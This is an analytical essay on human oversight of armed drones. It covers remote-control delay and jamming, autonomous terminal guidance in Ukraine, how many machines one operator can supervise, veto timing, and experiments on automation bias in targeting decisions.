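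In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan tested six jobs on a real robot arm: fetching a tool, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting samples into buckets, opening and closing a valve, and digging. For each, they compared four ways of steering by hand with a system in which the computer did the well-defined parts. In the digging task, the operator decided where and when to dig and positioned the shovel, and the computer did the scooping and emptying. To remove a nut, the operator lined up the hand and gave a signal. The computer then turned the nut, pulled back to test whether it was off, and repeated the cycle if it was not.

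The shared arrangement was faster than three of the four manual methods. The fourth, a master-slave arm that let operators feel the forces on the distant hand, was slightly faster but produced more errors. Untrained people gained the most from the computer's help. Brooks and Sheridan ran all these tests with no delay in the link. They predicted a larger advantage with a poor link, which is plausible given Black's results, but had not yet tested it.

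In the sorting task, operators occasionally pressed the wrong button, and the computer put the sample in the wrong bucket. Operators still chose the bucket, but the computer controlled the movement, so they had no further chance to hesitate while the sample was being moved.

Designers can also reduce the effect of delay while still letting the person choose the whole path. Hall (2004), in *Model Following Control Strategies and Human Interface Techniques*, had 18 people steer a simulated undersea vehicle through hoops. Some of the time they steered an idealised vehicle on the screen, which responded at once, while a controller aboard the "real" one made it follow the same path. With a delay of 1.25 seconds, this arrangement cut completion times and improved accuracy. With no delay it made both worse, perhaps because the small differences between the two vehicles confused people.

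### Jamming

A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out the signal meant for a receiver. It can cut off the pilot's commands, the video from the drone, or the satellite signals that the drone uses to find its position. Delay slows the pilot's reactions, but a pilot who loses the video can't see where to steer.

The war in Ukraine made losing the radio link an everyday problem because both sides came to rely on first-person-view drones, small, cheap aircraft carrying explosives. A pilot wearing goggles steers the drone into a target using video from its nose. The link tends to be worst near the target, where the pilot needs it most. Soldiers put jammers on or near the things they want to protect, and as the drone descends, hills and buildings come between it and the pilot's antenna.

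Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming explains only some of these failures, because the failure rate varied with the pilots' skill as well as the section of front.

### A cable or a program

One response is to do without radio. A fibre-optic drone trails a hair-thin glass cable from a reel, and its pilot steers it through the cable, much as the under-ice vehicle's pilot does. Russian forces began using such drones in 2024 and Ukrainian forces followed. By 2025 both were flying them 10 to 20 kilometres. Radio noise doesn't affect the cable, and light travels through 20 kilometres of glass in about a ten-thousandth of a second, so distance adds no noticeable delay. However, the reel is heavy, and the cable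 can snag or break.

A pilot still makes the decisions when a weapon is controlled by cable instead of radio. The pilot finds the target, chooses to attack it and steers until the video cuts out, with a clearer view than radio usually gives. The pilot can still turn away in the last second, for example after seeing a child.

The other response is guidance software aboard the drone. The pilot flies most of the way by radio, then picks out a target on the screen and marks it. The software then tracks the marked object in the camera's picture and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. This last part of the flight needs the finest corrections, so the division of labour is similar to the one Brooks and Sheridan tested.

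Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need between six and seven drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it, which would be a strong reason to buy it. But the comparison is rough. Watling and Reynolds's figures imply that 20–40 percent of ordinary drones reached their targets, which would make the improvement much smaller. Crews also choose which drones to send against which targets, so some of the difference may come from easier targets or better pilots.

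Figures on scale often come from the companies that sell these systems. Auterion, which makes guidance modules of this kind, announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 of them by the end of the year. This figure covers planned deliveries and does not show how many drones flew with the module or how often they hit their targets.

### The attack of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, with small drones hidden in lorries and launched nearby. President Zelensky said that the service had used 117 drones with a corresponding number of operators, so this was not a swarm commanded by one computer.

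The service later described the control system as a mixture of artificial intelligence and manual intervention by operators. It said that when some drones lost their signal, they switched to software and continued along a preplanned route, and that the warhead went off automatically once the drone reached its designated target. It did not say how many drones had done this.

That account comes from the organisation that carried out the attack, which had reasons to make its technology look impressive. Video from the drones clearly shows some of them approaching parked bombers, but a viewer can't reliably tell whether a person or a program was steering. There is good evidence that pilots took part. The claim that software took over rests on the service's own statement, which is plausible but hard to check.

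If the statement is right, a program took over the steering from a person when the drone lost its signal. Nobody decided this at that moment, because people had chosen beforehand what the drone should do if it lost contact. They had also chosen the bases, the routes and the aircraft. Large bombers parked on a military airfield are among the most favourable targets for such a program, because they stay still, look like little else and rarely have civilians around them. Letting a drone carry on after losing contact would be much riskier on a road through a village.

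### What has the pilot decided?

Suppose a pilot marks a vehicle when the drone is 800 metres away and flying at 25 metres a second. The software then steers for 32 seconds. Like the approver in the twelve-drone example, the pilot has judged the scene only as it looked at the start, and the vehicle may since have stopped beside a bus. The pilot can watch and call off the attack if the radio still works, but the software is meant for situations where jamming has cut the radio link, and then nobody can call off the attack.

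Defenders of this arrangement reasonably compare it to artillery. A shell can also be in the air for half a minute, and nobody can call it back, yet people generally regard the gunner as having decided where it would land. On this view, software that keeps a drone pointed at a marked vehicle only makes the weapon hit what its user chose. The ICRC draws a similar distinction when it says that locking on to a target someone has already chosen does not make a weapon autonomous.

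The comparison with a shell works as long as the software keeps following the same object. A shell flies to a place, whereas the drone flies to whatever its program identifies as the marked vehicle. If that vehicle passes behind a barn and a different one comes out, the program may mistake the second for the first, and it has then in effect selected a target. A designer can make the drone abandon the attack when the match becomes doubtful, or let it look for the nearest similar object. The second option would raise the hit rate, but the software, not the pilot, would then select the target, even though it still flies only the last stretch.

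| Drone | Who picks the object? | Who steers at the end? | Can a person call it off at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control | Pilot | Pilot | While the radio works |
| Fibre-optic cable | Pilot | Pilot | Unless the cable breaks |
| Software follows a marked object | Pilot | Software | Only if the radio still works |
| Software looks for a similar object | Software, from a description that people wrote | Software | Only if the radio still works |

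How long a program controls the last stretch of the flight is a poor guide to how much of the decision the pilot has given up. The pilot may still be the one choosing the target when the program follows one unmistakable ship for two minutes, but not when it spends five seconds picking among cars in a street.

### Would a better link settle the matter?

Where a control cable can reach the target, it removes both jamming and delay, which are most of the reason to let software steer. Hall's results suggest that software assistance designed for a slow link can hinder the operator on a fast one. An army that still prefers on-board guidance within a cable's reach would need another reason, such as the weight of the reel or trees that could snag the cable.

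Armed forces would have other reasons to hand decisions to machines even if communication links were perfect. Sheridan noted that supervisory control had advantages even without delay, when a machine had to react faster than a distant person could, for instance to avoid a collision. A gun defending a ship from a missile has to react that quickly even when its operator is a few metres away, and the operator may have very little time to veto its action. Distance also causes a delay that engineers cannot remove, because a signal relayed by a high satellite will always take half a second.

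Better technology can also make the pilot less necessary. When a link is slow, engineers often give the operator a simulation that predicts what the machine is about to do. Penin and Matsumoto describe a problem with this, which they call the Roseborough dilemma. If the simulation is nearly perfect, nobody needs to steer, because a program could carry out the task using the same model. They think perfect models are impossible in practice, so the operator still has a role. But a program that recognises vehicles well enough to mark them usefully on a pilot's screen already has much of what a drone needs to choose one itself.

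In the experiments on delay by McCandlish and by Brooks and Sheridan, people set the goal and the computer took over grasping, turning and scooping. The results are a good argument for armed forces to let software hold a drone on course, but they don't support letting it choose whom to attack. That choice requires judgement about people and places, rather than fine movements that delayed images disrupt.

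A drone that loses its link to jamming can fly home, land or crash in a field, so jamming doesn't force armed forces to hand decisions to machines either. If the drone is cheap, the direct cost is small. The bigger problem is that the enemy can reliably stop the attack by switching on a jammer. An army that expects to lose battles for that reason will be tempted to let its drones carry on alone, and more so if its opponent's drones already do.

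## How many machines can one person handle?

Operators are scarce even when the radio link works. The Predator and the Shadow, two American military drones, each needed a crew of two, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007). An army that wants thousands of cheap drones cannot train two people for each, so it would like one person to handle many machines. Engineers call the number of machines one person can handle at once the "fan-out", and they have been trying to predict it since the early 2000s.

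### The formulas

A person can look after several machines only if each can operate alone for a while. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably unattended. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again, including time to work out what is wrong. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give the example of a simple robot that travels in one compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time is shorter where there are more obstacles, so neglect time depends on the place as well as the robot.

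Olsen and Goodrich first calculate what fraction of a person's time one machine takes up, and then turn that fraction upside down to get the fan-out (FO). With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time:

Fraction of the person's time = IT / (IT + NT)

FO = (IT + NT) / IT

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, write the same formula in a form that is easier to picture:

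FO = NT / IT + 1

The ratio of neglect time to interaction time is the number of other machines a person can attend to while the first one runs alone, and the 1 is added to include the first machine. If the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 15, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. The operator spends 15 seconds on each machine in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

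For a team of different machines, Crandall and colleagues check whether each machine can run alone for as long as the operator needs to deal with all the others. Suppose a ground robot gets stuck after 20 seconds alone, and two aircraft take 15 seconds each to instruct. One person cannot handle all three, because the robot would have to wait 30 seconds while the operator instructs the aircraft. This is true however long the aircraft can fly unattended.

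Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT), during which a machine needs help and is not getting it:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each machine waits 15 seconds on average, the fan-out in the example falls from five to 60/30 + 1 = 3. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that anything is wrong.

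The estimate of five machines was optimistic even without waiting time, because it left the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each machine in the example needs the operator for 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20 percent of the time, so three machines keep the operator busy 60 percent of the time and four keep the operator busy 80 percent.

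Researchers can also measure fan-out directly, by adding machines until the results stop improving. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found a plateau at about eight robots in a simulated search, but it also reports tasks with no plateau. The formulas are still useful for planning. *FleetScape* (2026) describes how researchers used one to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for an experiment. Each drone needed its pilot about once every 263 seconds, and a manual takeover lasted about 38 seconds. If every interruption took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones.

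### Four drones and a distracted operator

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of them military officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Everyone did one half-hour session with seven such events and another with 13.

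The operators were divided into four groups of three, each with a different kind of help. One group had a table of times, and another had a coloured timeline. The third group's version added the computer's suggestions for avoiding busy periods. For the last group, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because operators had not noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds because of queues. Operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a dangerous area. Including the measured waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent. The reduction was smallest in veto mode, so automation helped, but operators still overlooked drones that needed attention. In the busier session, the computer's suggestions made things worse because operators became absorbed in perfecting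 the schedule and lost track of the drones.

The ranking of the four displays is uncertain because only three people used each version. The finding that people overlook machines is more convincing, because overlooked machines accounted for most of the waiting in both the easy and hard sessions.

An operator who overlooks a drone in consent mode wastes time and may let the target escape, but in veto mode an overlooked drone fires once the 30 seconds run out.

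Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that other experiments, by Ruff and colleagues, got better results from consent mode, in which the computer has to wait for approval. Operators with up to four drones performed better and understood the situation better, probably because having to approve each step kept them aware of what the drones were doing. But approving each step takes more work with every added drone, so consent mode may overwhelm an operator with twenty.

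### Twelve missiles, but not sixteen

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tried larger numbers, using weapons that needed much less help. In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When an urgent new target appeared, the operator had to choose which missile to redirect to it, while also handling other tasks. Operators coped with 12 missiles, but with 16 their performance and grasp of the situation were significantly worse.

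One person could handle twelve missiles because the missiles did all their own flying and navigation. The experiment tested how well people matched missiles to targets, a scheduling problem under time pressure. They did not have to decide whether a target was legitimate, which would have added work.

The other estimates that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues collected also depend on how much of the job the software does. With reliable automation, one person might fully control two drones, including their routes and cameras. The estimate was five for a mission against air defences. It was eight for a type of flying munition whose software would detect the targets and choose which munition attacked, while the person set the goals. A designer can therefore raise the fan-out by improving the autopilot or by taking the choice of targets away from the operator.

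### One commander and a hundred robots

A much larger number comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that developed swarms of small aircraft and ground robots for operations in cities. In November 2021, one of the programme's teams took its swarm to a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers yes to the question in its title.

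The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander launched plans that the team had prepared, or picked a tactic such as surveying the outside of a building. A program called the dispatcher could then choose suitable robots nearby, and the robots worked out their own paths without anyone steering them.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Every five seconds, a program turned the readings into a workload score out of 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores, or about 3 percent, were in the overload range.

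Some periods were worse than that average. Eight of the 12 shifts included some overload. When important visitors came to watch, the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16 percent of the scores in the first 35 minutes were in overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted four and a quarter minutes, on a day when the radio network kept failing. A commander recalled "flying blind" on another occasion, when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

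The workload scores are uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising one large drone. This is a serious gap because the job was mostly visual. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped build the system.

The "hundred robots" were 103 different vehicles that the commander deployed over the two-hour shift on the visitors' day. Some were simulated, and many of the real ones were out of action at any given moment. Other people changed batteries and watched for safety hazards. Still, the exercise is good evidence that one trained person can send a very large group of robots around a town and get useful work out of it.

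The exercise is much weaker evidence about attacks, because printed square codes stood in for civilians, enemy fighters and wanted people. The robots looked up each code in a table, so once a robot had read a code correctly, nobody had to judge whether it had found a civilian. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognising real objects could produce more errors and add to the commander's workload. Live video might help a commander check, but in earlier exercises the team found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost contact. Indoors, there was no link to carry it.

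Commanding a hundred robots was manageable when it made little difference which robot did what, but one commander felt "red lined" when picking vehicles individually. During one shift, real and simulated drones were both available for launch, and the dispatcher did not distinguish between them. Launching a real drone by mistake could have injured the safety crew, so the commander had to go through the drones by hand.

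### When the number keeps changing

Operators in a war would rarely have a fixed number of drones, because some crash and others arrive from elsewhere. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied how these changes affect the person watching. Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7.

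Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy was lower after an increase of eight or more, and higher after a decrease of that size, than when the number had stayed the same. Yet after a small decrease, people tended to rate the task at least as hard as when the number had stayed the same, as if they had not yet recovered from the larger group.

These were short clips with no weapons, and in a real system software could report a missing drone. Even so, the results suggest that a fixed limit such as "no more than 16 drones" would overlook how recently the operator took them over. An operator who has just taken over eight drones from a colleague may be less able to judge an attack than one who has been supervising 16 all morning.

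### How much attention does each attack get?

Fan-out depends on how a machine's performance is judged. Olsen and Goodrich leave this to the user, and for an assault they suggest counting targets destroyed and losses taken. If software has wrongly listed a farmer's lorry as a target, destroying it would improve the score. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that a robot heading into a dead end can look effective because it is closing quickly on its goal, until someone sees the whole route. A drone diving at a misidentified vehicle would look effective in the same way.

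The formula also gives hasty operators a higher fan-out. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, cutting the interaction time from 15 seconds to one raises the fan-out from 5 to 61. A designer might achieve that with a much clearer display or with an "approve all" button, and the formula gives the same result for both. In veto mode, an operator who never looks has an interaction time of zero, so the fan-out becomes infinite. Operators in an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, showed automation bias. They grew used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and they killed more non-targets under higher levels of automation.

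A better measure for weapons is the time a person can spend on each attack. Suppose every drone proposes one attack every ten minutes, and the operator can spend 70 percent of that time, or 420 seconds, judging attacks. With N drones, the operator has 420/N seconds for each attack. The last column below covers the case in veto mode where all the drones propose attacks at once and the operator has 30 seconds to deal with them all.

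| Drones | Seconds per attack, if attacks are evenly spaced | Seconds per attack, if all come at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 30 |
| 5 | 84 | 6 |
| 12 | 35 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 21 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

The time an operator needs varies from attack to attack. An operator might recognise a warship alone at sea almost at once, but need several minutes and another camera angle to assess a man carrying something long on his shoulder. Even so, 4.2 seconds is very little. *FleetScape* allowed a pilot five seconds just to understand the situation before taking over an inspection drone.

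The evenly spaced column is also too optimistic, because attacks tend to come in clusters. When a convoy drives into view, a dozen drones may find targets within the same minute. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes a related point about robots that call for help while learning manual tasks. It estimates that ten of them would keep one operator busy only 9 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the task, but cautions that these averages do not limit how many robots call at once.

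How often each drone proposes an attack matters as much as the number of drones. If each drone proposed only one attack every ten hours, an operator supervising a hundred drones would have about four minutes to judge each proposal. Limiting the number of drones per operator would therefore be a blunt safeguard. A more direct one would be to queue proposed attacks until the operator is free to judge them, which is possible in consent mode but not in veto mode.

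### Commanding a group as one unit

People who favour large swarms can reply that nobody expects an officer to supervise every shot a soldier fires. A lieutenant gives a platoon of about 30 soldiers a task and some limits, and the soldiers work out the details. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams similarly compared the swarm commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

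The comparison holds for searching and moving around. It also explains how the formula from Crandall and colleagues can give a fan-out of five when a commander at Fort Campbell managed around a hundred. The formula is for independent robots, which cannot do one another's jobs. If a single 15-second order sends twenty interchangeable drones to search a street, the operator in the earlier example could handle five groups of twenty. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system built for this kind of control, with one operator commanding more than 150 vehicles.

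One decision can also properly cover several shots. Suppose a commander spends two minutes confirming that a ship is an enemy warship and then sends ten drones to attack it. All ten attacks rest on the same judgement, so it would be misleading to divide the time by ten and say that each drone got 12 seconds. But if the commander sends the ten drones into a town to destroy any rocket launchers they find, software rather than the commander has to judge each vehicle separately.

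The platoon comparison leaves out the soldiers' own judgement. When a platoon attacks a farm, each soldier can see who they are aiming at and can hold fire if the person in the doorway is a child. Soldiers can question a strange order and must refuse a plainly criminal one. The lieutenant's attention is limited, but about 30 other people are also paying attention, including the sergeants who lead the squads. In a swarm with one commander, nobody else can judge the targets.

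Soldiers also make different mistakes. One may mistake a shovel for a rifle while another recognizes it. Drones running the same software on similar pictures are likely to make the same error, so a second drone's agreement is weaker evidence than a second soldier's.

If software eventually does better than soldiers, who get tired and frightened and sometimes shoot the wrong people, defenders of swarms would have a reason to trust it with the choice of targets. This would not support the original claim that a commander makes that choice by giving an order to the group.

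An army could direct a swarm as one unit when searching and still require a person to approve each target. One commander might then send out a hundred drones in five groups and review each proposed attack before it could go ahead. If the drones found targets faster than the commander could judge them, the army would have to assign more people or attack fewer targets.

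## Can a supervisor catch a machine's mistake in time?

In veto mode, a supervisor has to object to a mistake before the machine does something irreversible. Whether they can depends partly on whether they recognise the mistake and partly on whether they have enough time to object.

### The timing condition

The supervisor has to notice that the machine is about to attack, understand the scene well enough to judge it, and decide. The picture also takes time to arrive, and the veto takes time to travel back. A veto works only if

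N + U + D + L < M

N, U and D are the times the supervisor spends noticing, understanding and deciding, respectively. D includes the time to press the button. L is the link delay in both directions. M is the time between the machine's first warning that it will attack and the moment the attack becomes irreversible.

The last chance to stop an attack can come well before the weapon explodes. If nobody can steer a missile after launch, nobody can call it back once the drone releases it. If a drone dives at 25 metres a second and needs 50 metres to turn away, the last chance to stop it is two seconds before impact.

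The table shows two cases with invented but plausible numbers. In the first, a drone circling over a road reports that it will attack a parked lorry in two minutes. In the second, a ship's automatic gun classifies an approaching object as a threat when it is 3 kilometres away and opens fire when it is 1.5 kilometres away. The object flies at 300 metres a second, so it covers the 1.5 kilometres between those points in five seconds.

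| | Drone and parked lorry | Ship's gun |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing (N) | 20 s | 1 s |
| Understanding (U) | 45 s | 4 s |
| Deciding (D) | 10 s | 1 s |
| Link delay (L) | 1 s | 0 s |
| Total | 76 s | 6 s |
| Time available (M) | 120 s | 5 s |
| Result | 44 s to spare | 1 s too late |

Even with no communication delay, the gun's operator reacts too late to stop a mistaken attack. If the target is a friendly aircraft, its pilot could have been protected earlier, when someone decided to switch the gun to automatic with friendly aircraft nearby.

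In the slow case, the veto arrives with time to spare if the supervisor notices the warning within 20 seconds. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, however, overlooked drones waited an average of 264 seconds. If noticing the warning takes that long, the total rises to 320 seconds and the veto arrives 200 seconds late.

An alarm can shorten the time a supervisor takes to notice an attack, but it doesn't show whether the attack is a mistake. Software that has mistaken a school bus for a rocket launcher sends the same alert as software that has found a real launcher, so the supervisor still has to tell the two apart.

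A supervisor who decides in time can still fail to stop a mistaken attack by judging it wrongly. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe human oversight as the ability to make informed choices within adequate time, which covers both judgement and timing. If a supervisor reaches a decision in time for 90 percent of mistaken attacks and judges half of those correctly, the supervisor stops 45 percent of them. Doubling the time available would raise that to 50 percent at most, unless the extra time also improved the supervisor's judgement.

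### Watching for something that rarely happens

People are bad at watching for rare events. During the Second World War the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. He had people stare for two hours at a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally took a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline a loss of vigilance.

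Good software makes the problem worse in one respect, because the supervisor rarely sees a mistake. If the software wrongly proposes an attack once in 200 proposals and a supervisor sees 40 proposals in a shift, the supervisor will see an average of one mistake and 199 correct proposals every five shifts.

Loss of awareness is a separate problem. A supervisor may be alert and see the alarm at once, but not know where each drone is or why one of them turned north ten minutes ago. An operator who has been steering picks up this knowledge along the way, but a supervisor who has been monitoring may have to start from nothing, so U grows when the least time is available.

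Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) had people operate a simulated telerobot for handling nuclear material at several levels of automation. At times the automation failed and they had to take over. While it worked, more automation improved performance and reduced workload. When it failed, people who had used the most automated versions coped worse than those who had done more of the work themselves. An average over the whole session could hide this difference, because the automation worked most of the time.

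The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018) reports a similar pattern, described at a workshop on drones in civil airspace. In a limited experiment, supervisory control helped under normal circumstances but could slow things down as uncertainty grew, for example in a simulated accident. A wrongful attack is likely to begin in such a situation, with something on the ground that the designers had not expected.

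Consent mode helps keep supervisors aware by making them take part. It did best when Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared it with manual control and veto mode in a simulated search for targets. Twelve people each handled one, two and four drones. The computer's advice was always right for some of them and right 95 percent of the time for the others, and they weren't told which. People's ratings of their own workload, awareness and trust followed a less clear pattern than their performance, since the ratings also depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice.

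The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people catch mistakes. When 95 percent of the advice is correct, a person who sees 20 proposals will see about one bad one, so a dozen people provide only about a dozen chances to observe a mistake being caught or missed.

### Going along with the machine

Even a supervisor who is alert and has a clear picture may accept the machine's output without question, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers divide it into errors of omission, in which the supervisor fails to act because the computer raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which the supervisor follows wrong advice. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a computer, is called algorithm aversion. Both have happened in air defence. Patriot missile crews relied on faulty automated identification in 2003, and the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded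 correct information from their combat system in 1988.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment on the subject. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and did five practice rounds with feedback. In each of ten test rounds, they then had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

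People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. A random recommendation would contradict the first answer in only about half the rounds, so they probably changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements. The predicted rate of following the algorithm rose from 20 percent for people with the least background in artificial intelligence to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence in the machine.

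That reading is plausible, but a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. On average, people got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who can hardly do a task has good reason to listen to advice. When an algorithm gave the advice, people who got every practice round right switched answers about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got none right.

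A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), addresses some of this. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the comparison was limited to rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill and background, the rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

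Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. But they counted 1,592 rounds for the public, which is close to the number of all easier rounds with algorithmic advice (702 people, five rounds each, four ninths of the time, or 1,560). The 45 percent therefore appears to include people who were right from the start, received advice that matched their answer, and sensibly kept it. For the same reason, the chance that wrong advice would lead someone to abandon a right answer was probably higher than 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

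### Random advice about whether to kill

For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran one experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and another with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, people saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. People said from memory whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. In the instructions, the researchers reminded them that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children.

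The robot told people it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online. Accuracy fell because people's first answers were usually right, so the robot's random disagreements were mostly with right answers.

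People also became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement gave them no information. The robot's appearance mattered little. Online, people gave way to a talking humanoid 67.9 percent of the time and to a plain machine that displayed text 65.1 percent of the time. Designers are therefore unlikely to solve the problem by making the adviser look more like a machine.

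These rates may not apply to a weapon, for two reasons. People in the experiment never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its answers were guesses, whereas a crew that worked with such a system for weeks might well find out. They also could not look at the image again and had to rely on a memory they were unsure of. Those who reversed their decisions had been only about 50 percent confident to begin with, and in that position it is fairly reasonable to defer to a partner that seems competent.

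People who could check an aircraft against a guide followed wrong advice far less often than people who had only a fading memory, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different tasks. The approver described earlier who sees the word "launcher", a score and a button is closer to Holbrook's volunteers. The one with live video and local knowledge is closer to the people with the guide, which suggests that this approver would probably catch more mistakes, even if no more sceptical by nature.

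People can also learn a computer's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had done a classification task with help from a biased system kept making its errors after the experimenters removed it. An operator who distrusts the software and switches it off may therefore still judge the scene partly as the software would have.

### Which remedies have worked?

Militaries usually propose training first, and the West Point results are encouraging. The cadets, who all receive military training and some teaching about artificial intelligence, followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. But Kahn and colleagues did not assign anyone to be trained, so the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways before they arrived. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, when many more people had used chatbots and learned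 that they make things up.

Earlier experiments did assign training, with mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) tested professional airline crews in a simulated cockpit, neither the training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation made a detectable difference. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) accept that otherwise knowledgeable users can make even obvious errors. They recommend changing system design and procedures as well as training, which seems wise given the airline result.

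Another remedy is to show how confident the software is. The aircraft experiments tested a crude version, in which the adviser was described either as one that "has undergone extensive testing and training" or as one still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds with the well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent with the one still in testing. For the matched members of the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

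Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. It shows that trained people pay attention to such a label, which they must do for it to be useful, but not that the label helped, because the "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. A confidence score would help a supervisor only if it were accurate where the drone was flying. If software trained on pictures of desert roads gives 90 percent scores in a wet European spring and is right 60 percent of the time, an attentive supervisor who believes the scores will approve more wrong attacks than one who ignores them.

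Forcing people to think for themselves has worked better, though in a task with much lower stakes. Buçinca and colleagues found that "cognitive forcing", such as making people commit to an answer before they see the computer's, reduced over-reliance in a task about planning healthy meals. People liked these designs least, which may matter for a system that crews have to use for hours. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying cognitive forcing with lethal decisions, by requiring a period of deliberation first or giving advice only when the person asks for it.

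Their own results suggest that asking for a first judgement may not be enough. Every volunteer had committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, yet most abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Horowitz and Kahn's design also asked for an answer first. Supervisors who must judge first probably also need evidence to judge from, such as another pass over the vehicle by a second camera.

A simple delay is easier to build. Designers could make a drone wait two minutes after its warning instead of 30 seconds. This would raise M with little drawback when the target is a parked lorry, but a gun defending a ship cannot wait. A delay alone also does not improve vigilance or reduce bias, because a supervisor who has stopped watching will not use the extra 90 seconds.

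### A second pair of eyes

Armies often add a second reviewer to an important decision. If each reviewer misses 40 of every 100 wrong proposals, and their mistakes are independent, only 16 get past both. But if the second reviewer sees the same picture, the same label and the first reviewer's approval, their mistakes are not independent, and the second may miss nearly all of the 40 that the first missed.

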